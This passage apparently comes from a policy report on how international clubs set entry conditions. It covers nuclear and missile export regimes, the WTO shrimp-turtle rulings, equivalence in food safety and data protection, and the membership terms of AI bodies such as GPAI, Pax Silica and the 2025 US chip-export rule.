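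However, full inspection cannot be the equivalent of treaty membership for a nuclear-armed state, since the treaty does not require it of France or China either. The treaty does legally oblige them not to help others get nuclear weapons, to make nuclear exports only under inspection, and to negotiate towards disarmament. Hibbs suggests that the NSG could ask India to make the same legally binding commitments. If India refused, safety would be a substantial reason for its exclusion. If it accepted and the members still turned it away, their remaining objection would be to India's status or to India itself.

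The condition is a sensible test for most applicants but a poor one for India. Whether India is wrongly excluded depends partly on how much its entry would damage the treaty, which nobody can measure in advance.

### The missile regime's unwritten condition

In 1993 the Clinton administration adopted a policy of generally supporting a country's entry to the MTCR only if it gave up ballistic missiles in the class the regime controls most strictly, which starts at a range of 300 kilometres. The policy exempted recognised nuclear powers. Three of the regime's seven founders, the United States, Britain and France, had such missiles and kept them.

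This condition was one member's rule for using its veto, so applicants could not ignore it even though it does not appear among the regime's own admission factors. Argentina dismantled its Condor II missile programme before joining in 1993, and South Africa ended work on its long-range rockets before joining in 1995.

Requiring new members to give up their missiles served a purpose besides protecting the founders' position. MTCR members tend to trade missile technology more easily with one another, so a country could use its membership to improve its own arsenal. Letting newcomers keep their missiles would also reward governments for building them before applying. But the regime exists to control exports, and a country that has its own missiles may still control its exports very well.

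The exceptions suggest that American officials weighed each case:

- **Russia** joined in 1995 and, as a recognised nuclear power, kept its missiles.
- **Ukraine** joined in 1998 and kept its Soviet-built Scuds.
- **South Korea** joined in 2001 under a deal with Washington that let it build missiles with a range of up to 300 kilometres. The United States accepted a range of 800 kilometres in 2012 and dropped the limit altogether in 2021.
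- **India** joined in 2016 and kept an arsenal that included missiles with a range of several thousand kilometres.

India is the hardest case to fit to the policy, because it is neither a recognised nuclear power nor a country with only a few remaining Scud missiles. By 2016 the United States wanted India as a partner in Asia, and it had promised in 2010 to support India's membership.

#### China's application of 2004

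China had promised in the 1990s to respect the MTCR's main limits, and in 2002 it published its own controls on missile exports. It applied to join in 2004, but the members discussed it that October and did not reach consensus. The United States and others doubted that China enforced its new rules, since Chinese companies were still selling missile technology to countries such as Iran. The United States had penalised several of those companies.

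On this evidence, China was refused mainly for safety reasons. It had the right laws on paper, but the objection was to the results. The test of what would have to change supports this conclusion, because American officials asked China to stop the sales, and nobody asked it to give up its missiles.

But the NSG had admitted China a few months earlier, despite similar worries. According to Hibbs, members worried that China might lack the commitment or the capacity to control nuclear exports, because Chinese firms had supplied sensitive technology to countries seeking weapons. The NSG also accepted a letter from China to the IAEA which said that China would follow the Guidelines "once admitted", not that it was already following them. By IDSA's reading, this fell short of the group's own procedure.

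China also told the group about its continuing nuclear work in Pakistan, including a second power reactor at Chashma. Members accepted that work because China had agreed to it earlier. China later built more reactors in Pakistan, and the United States argued that the arrangement did not cover them. The reactors are under IAEA inspection, so building them is not the same as selling bomb technology. But most members think they breach the 1992 trade rule, which makes China at least a possible case of wrongful admission. Excluding China, however, would have left a major nuclear supplier with no commitment to the rules.

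### India and China across the four regimes

India joined the MTCR in June 2016, three days after the Seoul meeting ended without a decision on its NSG application. It joined Wassenaar in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018, and by 2023 it was chairing Wassenaar's plenary.

| | India | China |
|---|---|---|
| NSG | Applied 2016, not admitted | Admitted 2004 |
| MTCR | Admitted 2016 | Applied 2004, not admitted |
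| Wassenaar | Admitted 2017 | Not a member |
| Australia Group | Admitted 2018 | Not a member |

India has joined the three supplier regimes that China does not belong to, but not the fourth, where China is a member and can vote on admissions.

Unlike the NSG, Wassenaar's members admitted India, even though Wassenaar's founding document also names adherence to the NPT among the factors for admission. Those members included Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which had resisted India's trade exemption in the NSG until the last days of the negotiations in 2008. All of the members treated the lack of India's signature on the NPT as something other evidence could outweigh.

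This does not prove that China's vote alone keeps India out of the NSG. A government can reasonably think that the nuclear treaty matters more in a nuclear group than in one that covers rifles and machine tools. In December 2016, the Arms Control Association also described principled opposition from several members, some of whom might have held out even if China had agreed. China's stated demand for general criteria may be sincere. The members could find out by agreeing on criteria that India meets and then asking China to vote.

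India's entry to the MTCR offers a clearer case of a political objection. Press reports in 2015 said that Italy was blocking the application because India was holding two Italian marines accused of killing two fishermen, a dispute unrelated to India's export controls. The second marine went home at the end of May 2016, and India joined within a month.

Most admissions cause no such trouble. Hibbs wrote in early 2016 that no NSG member had ever blocked a candidate for reasons of national interest. The written factors may largely determine which ordinary applicants get in, partly because they discourage applications from countries that would fail. The votes matter most for large countries with both strong friends and strong rivals.

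### Research on alliances and membership

Two large countries are a small sample, and both are unusual. Political scientists have looked for the same pattern in other kinds of organisation. In *The forces of attraction*, Davis and Pratt (2020) studied 231 economic organisations with formal charters from 1949 to 2014. They left out organisations that admit anyone who applies and, for regional organisations, countries outside the region. They recorded whether each remaining country was a member of each organisation in each year. This gave 570,695 observations, and the country was a member in 36.9 per cent of them.

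Their main measure of foreign-policy similarity is the share of an organisation's members with which a country has a formal alliance. A country allied with five members of a twenty-member body scores 0.25. They repeated the analysis, measuring similarity by countries' whole sets of alliances and by their votes in the United Nations. They also accounted for trade, wealth, democracy, distance and past conflicts.

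Countries were more likely to belong to organisations whose members were their allies. An increase of one standard deviation (0.27) in the alliance score raised the probability of membership from about 35 to 41 per cent. An alliance with the organisation's largest economy raised it by 12 percentage points. The pattern held for both founding members and later joiners, and it continued after the Cold War.

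Membership may lead to alliances, or something else may cause both. Davis and Pratt therefore looked at 68 countries whose alliances changed abruptly, as Turkey's did when it joined NATO in 1952. In the next five years, these countries were more likely to join organisations with their new allies and less likely to join organisations with their former allies. This is better evidence that alliances affect membership, although a government that changes sides usually changes its economic policy too, which could also explain the result.

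#### What "44 per cent" means

Davis and Pratt also estimated how much weight politics carries compared with economic interest. They treated each observation as a mixture of two explanations:

P(member) = π × P(member, predicted from alliances) + (1 − π) × P(member, predicted from trade)

Here π is the weight on the explanation from alliances. It averaged 0.44, and rose to 0.56 when ties with the organisation's leading economy replaced ties with the average member.

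The 44 per cent figure is only a rough measure of how often politics decides applications. The main sample counts every year of continued membership, so a country that joined in 1961 and stayed appears more than fifty times. The data also do not separate countries that an organisation refused from those that never applied. The model estimates how much alliances and trade each contribute to membership, but allies often have similar laws and agencies as well, so some of what looks like favouritism towards allies could be a preference for countries that resemble the members. The controls for wealth and democracy reduce this problem but do not remove it.

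Christina Davis develops the argument in her book *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023), which adds case histories, including the world trade system and the OECD. Her article with Pratt gives similar examples. Turkey became a founding member of the OECD in 1961 although it had little to contribute to economic coordination, and the United States later backed South Korea's entry despite Korean reservations about opening its financial markets. If the body's purpose is purely economic, such cases show how politics can lead to a wrongful admission. The members may have thought a firmer alliance justified these decisions.

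Other scholars give reasons for caution about how much depends on admission. Allison Carnegie argued in 2014 that WTO membership increases trade most between countries with poor political relations, because the rules stop one from using trade to extract concessions from the other. If so, a club that admits mainly friends gives up much of the benefit it could provide. Randall Stone, in *Controlling Institutions* (2011), argues that powerful states keep informal ways to override an organisation's rules when their main interests are at stake. Counting members would not capture this influence. For example, American pressure won India a trade exemption that gave it most of the commercial benefit of membership without a seat.

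#### Do the findings apply to supplier regimes?

Davis and Pratt's main sample excludes the supplier regimes because they are not economic organisations and have no formal charters. Davis and Pratt also found that the link between alliances and membership was more than twice as strong in security organisations as in economic ones. This makes a political effect in the supplier regimes more likely, but many security organisations exist to serve an alliance, whereas the NSG does not and had the Soviet Union among its founders.

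Alliances mattered less in organisations that admit members by unanimity or a large majority. The supplier regimes admit members this way, so a powerful ally may help an applicant less there than elsewhere. India's NSG application failed despite American support. Unanimity limits favouritism, but it also lets a single rival member block an applicant.

### Vague factors and precise ones

Davis and Pratt argue that vague membership rules let members admit some states and exclude others for strategic reasons. Many of the supplier regimes' rules are vague. No country can prove that its export controls are "fully effective" or that it is "supportive" of international efforts against weapons of mass destruction, so a member can always judge that an applicant it dislikes falls short and that one it likes qualifies. In the NSG, American officials argued for a loose reading of the treaty factor when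 they wanted to admit India, while China, which had benefited from a loose reading of the procedure in 2004, asked for firm criteria.

A precise factor is harder for members to interpret as they like. They can check whether a country has an inspection agreement in force, and Argentina got its seat a month after its agreement took effect. The applicant knows what to do, and a member that still objects once the applicant has done it has to find another reason. Hibbs recommends agreed benchmarks for much the same purpose. They might include a record of prosecuting firms that break export rules, which is better evidence of results than the existence of a law.

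A precise condition can still be irrelevant. The NPT's cut-off date of 1 January 1967 is clear, but India cannot meet it however well it controls its exports, because its first test came later. Drafting precise terms can also become political, as the objections to Grossi's nine commitments showed. That problem is smaller if members agree on the terms before they know who will apply, which is no longer possible for India and Pakistan.

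Even with well-chosen criteria, members can still veto an applicant. Grossi's last commitment was meant to limit the veto, but only for a new member voting on another applicant from outside the treaty, so existing members would have kept theirs. A stricter rule could require any member that blocks an applicant to name the factor the applicant fails and give the evidence. A determined rival could still invent a reason, but Italy would have had trouble linking its dispute with India over two marines to a missile-control factor.

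## Requiring the same result instead of the same rule

Making members explain a refusal does little for an applicant if the written terms allow only the founders' practices. The main alternative is equivalence, which means accepting a different rule that achieves the same level of protection. Governments have tried this for decades in trade, where an importing country has to decide whether another country's food, fishing or privacy rules work as well as its own.

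### The shrimp dispute

Shrimp trawlers drag nets through the water for hours, and sea turtles caught in them drown. A turtle excluder device is a grid fitted inside the net, with an opening that lets turtles out while the shrimp pass through to the back. In 1987 the United States required its own trawlers to use the devices, or to tow for shorter periods, in areas where many turtles were dying. The rules took full effect in 1990 and later covered nearly all waters where trawlers might catch turtles.

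Congress extended the policy to foreign fleets in November 1989. From May 1991, Section 609 of a new law banned imports of shrimp caught with gear that could harm turtles, unless the United States had certified the country that caught it. A country could qualify if its fishing posed no threat to turtles, for example because none lived in its waters. Otherwise it had to show that its programme for protecting turtles was comparable to the American one and that its boats caught turtles at a comparable rate.

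The catch rate was a result condition, but the State Department's 1996 guidelines turned it into a form condition. The WTO's *United States* (1998), the appeal report on the dispute, records that officials would deem a country's rate comparable if the country required the devices as the United States did, so nobody had to count the turtles caught.

At first the ban covered only fourteen countries in the wider Caribbean and western Atlantic, which had three years to adapt. In December 1995 an American court ruled that the law applied worldwide and ordered the State Department to enforce it by 1 May 1996. That gave every other exporter four months to adapt, including India, which had an estimated 47,000 mechanised nets. In October 1996 India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand took the dispute to the WTO.

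#### The ruling of 1998

The case reached the Appellate Body, which heard final appeals in WTO disputes. The judges accepted the American aim, since trade law lets a country restrict imports to conserve an exhaustible natural resource. But a country using this exception may not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, and the judges found that the United States had done both.

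The judges objected mainly that American officials required foreign governments to adopt a programme "essentially the same" as the American one. The statute required only a comparable programme, and under the guidelines officials were supposed to consider other ways of protecting turtles. In practice, they checked only whether a country required the devices or fell within one of the few exceptions open to American boats. The judges reasoned that a government may apply a single rule to all its own citizens, but may not use an embargo to impose that rule on other countries without asking whether it suits their conditions.

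The United States also refused shrimp caught by boats that used approved devices if the boats fished in the waters of an uncertified country. The judges found this hard to reconcile with protecting turtles, and thought it suggested that the United States was more concerned with changing other countries' laws.

The judges also criticised the procedure. Applicants had no formal hearing, received no written reasons and could not appeal. A refused country found out when its name was missing from the published list. The United States had also negotiated seriously with some countries in the Americas and given them more help with the devices, while making little effort with the four complainants. It defended the shorter deadline by pointing out that the devices had improved since 1991. The judges rejected this defence because a government still needed time to pass rules and equip hundreds or thousands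 of boats. American trawlers had been given about three years before the 1987 rules took full effect.

#### The revised rule and the ruling of 2001

The United States kept the law and the import ban but issued new guidelines in July 1999. A country that did not require the devices could now qualify by showing that it enforced a programme that protected turtles as effectively. Officials had to take full account of differences in fishing conditions and of other measures, such as protecting nesting beaches. If a country seemed likely to fail, officials would tell it why, advise it on how to qualify and let it send more information.

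Malaysia went back to the WTO. It argued that the United States was still setting the terms alone and had to conclude an agreement with the exporting countries before banning their shrimp. Malaysia also complained that the guidelines did not provide for its boats, which trawled for fish and caught shrimp only as a by-product.

The WTO's *United States* (2001), the report on this second appeal, rejected all three arguments. The United States only had to negotiate seriously and in good faith, because requiring it to conclude an agreement would let any negotiating partner veto its compliance with trade law. The guidelines had to be flexible enough for officials to consider Malaysia's conditions, but they did not have to list every country's conditions in advance. Malaysia had never applied for certification, so nobody could say how officials would have treated it. Above all, the judges saw an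 "important difference" between demanding essentially the same programme and demanding one comparable in effectiveness. The second let each country choose a programme that suited its own waters.

"Comparable in effectiveness" still does not specify what officials should compare. Suppose that American trawlers would catch 10 turtles per thousand hours without the devices, and that the devices release 97 per cent of them, leaving a catch of 0.3. Another country's trawlers catch only 0.2 per thousand hours without any devices, because turtles are rare in its waters. That country does better if officials compare the harm that remains, but fails if they compare the share of harm prevented, because it prevents none. The American statute referred to the average catch rate, which suggests the first comparison. A body that adopts a result condition has to specify the comparison, or its members can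 pick whichever one suits their view of the applicant.

#### What carries over to membership

The four complainants already had a right under WTO rules to sell shrimp to the United States, so the United States had to justify taking it away. An applicant to the FATF or a supplier regime has no such right to a seat, so the rulings give it no legal claim if it is refused. A club also has good reason to ask for stronger evidence than an importer would, because it takes a bigger risk. Customs officers can turn back a bad shipment, while a bad member can read confidential papers and block decisions for years.

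The reasoning about what a condition is for still applies to clubs. A condition probably no longer serves a club's purpose if the club would refuse an applicant who acts as its members do because the surrounding law is different, as the United States refused shrimp from boats with approved devices. Clubs could also give applicants a hearing, written reasons and as much time to adapt as the founders had. Members would still not be obliged to admit anyone.

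#### Who qualifies now

In April 2026, the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, listed 12 nations that the State Department had certified for having comparable programmes. It listed another 24 nations and Hong Kong as certified because their fishing posed no threat to turtles. The numbers were nearly the same in 2006, when the State Department's *Certifications Pursuant to Section 609 of Public Law 101–162* (2006) listed 14 nations in the first group, and 24 nations and Hong Kong in the second.

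None of the four complainants is on the 2026 list. They may have had little reason to apply, since farmed shrimp needs no certification and India and Thailand both farm it on a large scale. Eight of the 12 nations with comparable programmes were among the 14 that originally had three years to adapt.

The notice does not record what gear those 12 nations require, so we can't tell from it whether any qualified by another method. But it also approves four trawl fisheries in Australia and French Guiana for their turtle protection, and all four use the devices. The other single fisheries on the list, such as one in Japan that catches shrimp in baskets, qualified because they posed no threat to turtles. The freedom to use another method seems to have produced little variety. That may be because the devices are cheap and work well, in which case copying them is sensible.

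### Food safety

The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health has contained an equivalence rule since 1995. Under Article 4, an importing country must accept another country's measures, even if they differ from its own, when the exporting country "objectively demonstrates" that they achieve the level of protection the importing country has chosen.

An importer might choose a level of protection that its own measures do not reach. On one reading of the agreement, it could then reject an exporter's measures even if they worked as well as its own or better. *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (Delev and Greaves Siew, 2024) argues that an exporter should only have to match what the importer's own measures achieve. The WTO committee that oversees the agreement takes the same view. For a club, this means comparing applicants with what the founders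 achieve, which may fall well short of their stated aims.

By January 2024, governments had notified the committee of only 11 decisions to recognise equivalence, eight of them made by the United States. Six were decisions by developed countries in favour of developing ones, three were between developed countries, and in two a developing country recognised a developed one. Poorer exporters can therefore gain recognition, though few have done so formally.

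Notifications understate how often governments accept equivalence. The European Union uses the principle widely but has notified little. The article's abstract counts thirty-six decisions since 1995 and does not explain the difference. The figures also don't include how many countries applied, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. The evidence of dissatisfaction is better. Of the 575 trade concerns that governments had raised in the committee, 57 involved equivalence, and developing countries acting without developed partners raised 31 of these.

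Delev and Greaves Siew think trust between regulators explains much of the success that does occur. One of their main examples is Australia and New Zealand, which recognise each other's food standards. But the two countries have also made those standards similar, so it is hard to tell how much of the trust comes from similarity. Another example is the European Union's internal market, which relies on many shared rules and a common court. Where regulators disagree about what counts as evidence, recognition is much harder. The United States and the European Union argued for years over beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, partly because they judged uncertain risks differently.

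### Data protection

The European Union restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries. Transfers are simplest under an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects data well enough. In 2015, in a case that the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems started, the EU's Court of Justice held that adequate protection had to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. The WTO's judges used a similar phrase against the United States, but they applied it to the programme rather than the level of protection. The Court of Justice expressly allowed other countries to use different means, as long as they worked in practice.

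The test still includes a condition about institutional form. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, the Commission must consider whether the country has an independent data-protection authority that functions effectively. South Korea's talks with the Commission stalled partly because its regulator was not independent enough. Korea reorganised the regulator in 2020 and received its decision the next year. Japan set up an independent commission in 2016 and added special rules for data from Europe before its decision in 2019.

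By the middle of 2025 the Commission had recognised fifteen countries and territories. Many of them, including Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man, Argentina and Uruguay, had already borrowed heavily from European law. The United States is the main exception, because it has no general federal privacy law for business. The Commission has instead approved a series of special arrangements, under which American companies promise to follow principles close to the EU's. The Court of Justice struck down the first in 2015 and the second in 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies could collect Europeans' data and those affected had too little redress. The third, from 2023, relies on new American limits on surveillance and a special review court. A lower EU court upheld it in September 2025.

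The repeated attempts suggest that an important partner gets more patience, as India did from the FATF. The Court also examined American surveillance more closely than it can usually examine EU members' surveillance, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. An EU government whose intelligence agencies failed the same test would not lose the free flow of data within the EU.

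In all three systems, most of the countries that qualified by protecting something, rather than by posing no threat, seem to have copied at least part of the original rule. The records cannot show whether they copied it because it worked or because officials most easily recognised what they already knew.

### A procedure for testing an entry condition

These disputes suggest six steps that founders could take before writing any condition into an entry standard, including one for an AI body.

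1. **Name the harm.** The founders should describe an event they want to prevent, such as a turtle drowning in a net. "Weak regulation" is too vague, because it describes a difference from the founders' own arrangements.
2. **State how the condition reduces the harm.** They should be able to explain each link between the required law or agency and the harmful event. If they cannot, the condition may be in the standard only because they already meet it.
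3. **Ask whether another method would do as well.** The State Department assumed that only one device could protect turtles, so its officials had no reason to look at anything else.
4. **Say what evidence would show that.** An applicant needs to know in advance what to measure, over what period and how good the figures must be. Without this, members can keep asking for more evidence.
5. **Ask whether the founders pass.** The same evidence should come from the founders, and they should have no more time to correct their failures than applicants do.
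6. **Choose who judges.** The assessors should hear the applicant and give written reasons, and somebody else should hear appeals.

Suppose a supplier regime tries to keep machine tools out of secret weapons programmes by requiring every member to have an export-licensing law. The law lets officials stop a sale and punish the seller. An applicant has no such law, but a single state-owned firm makes all its controlled machine tools and a minister must approve each sale, so the minister can already stop one.

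The applicant could prove that the arrangement works by opening its record of refused orders and letting researchers send the firm enquiries from invented buyers, much as Sharman did with company sellers. The researchers would send the same enquiries to firms in the founding countries. Assessors might find that the minister reliably refuses suspicious buyers but has no power over a private trader who buys a machine and resells it abroad. The minister's approval would then fail to serve one purpose of the licensing law. The members could ask the applicant to close that gap, by a short decree if it preferred, without asking it to copy their whole system.

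### Where the procedure breaks down

The procedure needs a result that someone can observe, and the worst harms are often rare. Suppose a country has gone twenty years without a known leak of weapons technology. If leaks happen at random at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is

P(no leaks) = e^(−*rT*)

This falls to 5 per cent when *rT* is about 3. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 20 years without a leak are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 3/20 a year, or about one leak every seven years. To show by its record alone that it leaks less than once a century, the country would need 300 years without a leak. Even that assumes somebody would notice every leak.

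Assessors can instead test the steps that are supposed to prevent the harm, using trial purchases or emergency exercises. These tests produce evidence within months, but they measure only what the assessors thought to test. The FATF's effectiveness ratings have a similar weakness, because they mostly record what the authorities do.

Judging each case separately also takes time. A separate American law requires countries that export fish to the United States to provide reasonable proof of how their fishing affects ocean mammals. According to the US National Sea Grant Law Center, the National Marine Fisheries Service received a petition in 2008 to ban swordfish from countries that had not provided this proof. The restrictions in the Service's notice, NMFS (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026, more than seventeen years later. The government spent some of that time writing the rules and letting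 exporters adapt, as well as assessing evidence. But a small country that has to prove its case from scratch may find it easier to copy the founders' law, even where the law suits it badly.

The founders usually also judge the applicants. The State Department decides on shrimp, the importing government on food, and the Commission on data. Outside judges can correct a biased decision, but not always in the applicant's favour. The EU's Court of Justice twice overturned decisions that had favoured the United States. Outside judges also depend on the members' continued support. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had too few judges left to hear new appeals after December 2019. In a club that decides by consensus, any member could do the same unless the rules let judges stay in office until their successors arrived.

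Some conditions are also meant to help members work together, and for those a different rule with the same local result may not be enough. Examples include the supplier regimes' common control lists and matching definitions of money laundering, where having a common list or definition is part of the result the body wants. That argument covers only the parts that have to fit together, so it could justify a shared list without justifying a particular kind of ministry to enforce it.

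### When a form condition is justified

A simple comparison of costs can help founders decide whether to examine an unfamiliar arrangement or refuse it outright. Let *q* be the chance that the applicant would serve the body's purpose, *B* what the body loses by excluding a good member, and *L* what it loses by admitting a bad one. An examination costs *c* and passes a bad applicant with probability *e*. For simplicity, assume that it always recognises a good one. The expected costs are then:

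- refusing outright: *qB*
- examining: *c* + (1 − *q*)*eL*

With invented values of *q* = 0.6, *B* = 10, *c* = 1, *e* = 0.1 and *L* = 20, the expected loss is 6 from refusing the applicant and 1.8 from examining them, so the body should examine them. If a bad member would do ten times as much damage, *L* rises to 200 and the expected loss from examining rises to 9. The body should then refuse the applicant, even though they are more likely than not to be a good member.

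A strict form condition therefore makes most sense where a mistake would do great harm and assessors cannot reliably tell a good arrangement from a bad one. It is also justified only if the required form predicts the result, which the comparison assumes. If countries with the required agency cause the harm as often as countries without it, the condition excludes people for no gain. Founders should also expect to revisit the decision, because better tests lower *e* and may make an examination worthwhile.

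In less extreme cases, a body can keep the form as a shortcut and also let applicants qualify another way. Under the revised American guidelines, a country that requires and enforces turtle excluder devices qualifies without proving its catch rate, and any other country may show that a different programme works as well. Most applicants will probably take the shortcut, which saves everyone money. The body should still say in advance what evidence it would accept from the others, and pay for the assessment if an applicant is poor. Otherwise only countries that can afford a long argument will be able to use the alternative.

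## Entry terms that AI bodies and proposals have used

Since 2020, governments have founded several international bodies for AI. Most require less of new members than the FATF or the supplier regimes do, and some publish no entry terms. The most detailed terms came from a single government deciding who could buy its chips.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Fourteen countries and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in 2020. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the UK government, the founders promised to support AI that respects human rights and "shared democratic values", as described in the OECD's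 2019 Recommendation on AI. The Recommendation is a short, non-binding list of principles such as fairness, transparency and safety. Twelve of the fourteen countries belonged to the OECD, so they had already adopted it.

India had not adhered to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, but it had endorsed a similar list of principles through the G20. GPAI's first rules allowed countries in that position to apply. Under the OECD's *Terms of Reference* (2022), an applicant could either adhere to the Recommendation or endorse a set of principles in an annex. Members then decided on the application by a two-thirds majority, according to GPAI.

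GPAI merged with the OECD's own AI work in July 2024, and the terms became stricter. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists three conditions for new members, besides annual dues of 20,000 euros:

- adherence to the OECD Recommendation
- a "proactive role" in advancing responsible AI grounded in human rights
- the capacity to nominate experts who know enough about AI to be useful

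The annex is no longer an option, and admission now requires consensus, so any one of the 47 members can block an applicant. Before the merger, GPAI had 29 members, and it took ten of them to block one.

Adherence to the Recommendation is a status condition, taken directly from what most of the founders had already signed. It is also easy to meet, since the Recommendation creates no legal duties. Signing it therefore shows little about how a country governs AI. The condition on experts is also a status condition, because it concerns what the country has to offer. The "proactive role" is closest to a result condition, but it is as vague as the supplier regimes' "fully effective" export controls.

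Saudi Arabia's entry shows how loosely members can read that condition. Digital Watch's *Saudi Arabia steps into global AI leadership to shape AI future* reports that the Saudi data and AI authority led the accession. Saudi courts have imprisoned people for years over social media posts, yet every member admitted the country to a partnership whose terms mention human rights.

GPAI now has 46 member countries and the European Union. The countries are all 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. When the OECD (2024) announced the merger, it counted 44 countries and said it wanted more developing and emerging economies to join. Membership has grown by only two countries since. China is not a member, but it endorsed the G20's principles in 2019, as India did, so the content of the principles is unlikely to be the reason.

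### The network of AI safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Not all of its founding members had an institute like the British and American ones, although the network's name suggested this as a condition of entry.

The ten founders were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Canada announced its institute about a week before the meeting, South Korea opened one about a week after it, and France named its own the following January. Australia announced one only in November 2025, and Kenya had none when it joined. India announced an institute in January 2025 but is not a member. Germany and Italy signed the May 2024 statement from which the network grew, but did not become members.

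The network appears to have no published admission rule, and outsiders cannot tell whether India asked to join. The list of members does show that having an institute was neither necessary nor sufficient for membership.

In late 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped the word "institutes" from the group's name. The UK government announced the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and said Britain would be its coordinator. AISI (2026), the British institute, lists the same ten members after the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul. Two years without a new member could mean that the group is closed, or that it is a technical forum few governments have tried to join.

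### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened for signature a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's members had negotiated the text with the European Union and eleven non-member states: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay.

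Any state that took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention can sign it. Other states need an invitation from the Council's Committee of Ministers, which can issue one only after the treaty is in force and every party has agreed. The Committee must also approve the invitation by a two-thirds majority. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, and no signatory ratified it in the first year. Brazil, India and South Korea did not take part in the negotiations, so they cannot be invited until enough other states have ratified.

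The treaty lists no criteria for an invitation. The drafters took the procedure almost unchanged from the Council's 2001 cybercrime convention. The founders therefore copied their own practice here, but that practice was a procedure rather than a way of governing AI.

After joining, a party has to assess the risks of AI systems, offer remedies to people whose rights they harm, and provide effective and independent oversight through an institution of its choice. It has more choice over private companies, where it can either apply the treaty's own duties or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the same purpose. According to press reports at the time, American negotiators had pushed for this choice. One founder's unusual domestic position thus made the treaty more flexible for every party, just as Swiss banking practice made the FATF's rule on identifying customers more flexible.

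### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, lists seven signatories to the founding declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

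The *Pax Silica Declaration* refers to "trusted partners" and to suppliers "committed to fair market practices", but it does not define either phrase or set out how a country joins. In practice, the United States invites countries to join. The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026) reports that when the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026, its minister of state said that joining gave "the confirmation that you are a trusted partner". On that account, joining confers trusted status as well as requiring it.

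ITIF counted 25 signatories by August 2026. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. The difference is probably Taiwan, which attended the launch only as a guest. The members have different political systems, since The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Argentina, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Sweden among them. They also differ in their approach to AI law. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) reports that the EU joined, and the EU regulates AI much more heavily than the United States does.

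A likelier common factor is usefulness to the supply chain. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, calls the group a "coalition of capabilities". Usefulness would be a reasonable status condition for a body of this kind, much like the supplier regimes' interest in states that have something to supply. But it does not fully explain the membership. Canada has plenty of minerals and energy and attended the launch as a guest, yet Bean reports criticism of the group for leaving out both Canada and Mexico.

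A separate statement that 35 countries signed in June 2026 shows American policy more clearly. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. Pax Silica's founding declaration does not require members to sign this statement. Such a requirement would be a form condition taken from the group's leading founder.

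The group may be starting to write more specific terms. On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a further declaration at what the State Department called a "Founders Retreat" in San Francisco. The text, carried in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that the signatories will protect, and provides for working groups. The signatories were the seven original members plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which had joined since. The European Union did not sign. If the working groups turn these definitions into requirements, most of the present members will have had no part in writing them.

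China's foreign ministry objected the next day, saying that countries should not be "forming exclusive groupings" on AI. Tseng (2026) reported this in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* for The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government.

### China's proposed organisation

China had offered an alternative in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. China suggested Shanghai as the organization's headquarters. Officials described it as open and inclusive, and emphasized helping developing countries build up their own AI.

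The proposal stated no entry conditions, so none could be traced to Chinese practice. A body that has no powers yet also has little reason to exclude anyone. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, founded in 2015 under China's leadership, suggests what more definite terms might look like. It accepts members of the World Bank or the Asian Development Bank, a broad condition that does not require countries to follow Chinese practice. But China holds about a quarter of the votes, enough to block the bank's most important decisions. A country could likewise join the AI organisation easily and still have little influence over its rules.

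### The American chip rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration published a rule on exports of advanced AI chips through the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. The rule worked much like an entry standard, because a country or company had to meet written conditions to get something the United States controlled, although there was no organisation to join. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the rule's purpose as spreading the technology to places that raised no security concern.

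The rule sorted the world into three tiers:

| Tier | Who was in it | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | Few limits |
| Second | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland | Limits on the total for each country, with exceptions for approved operators |
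| Third | Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, including China | Almost none |

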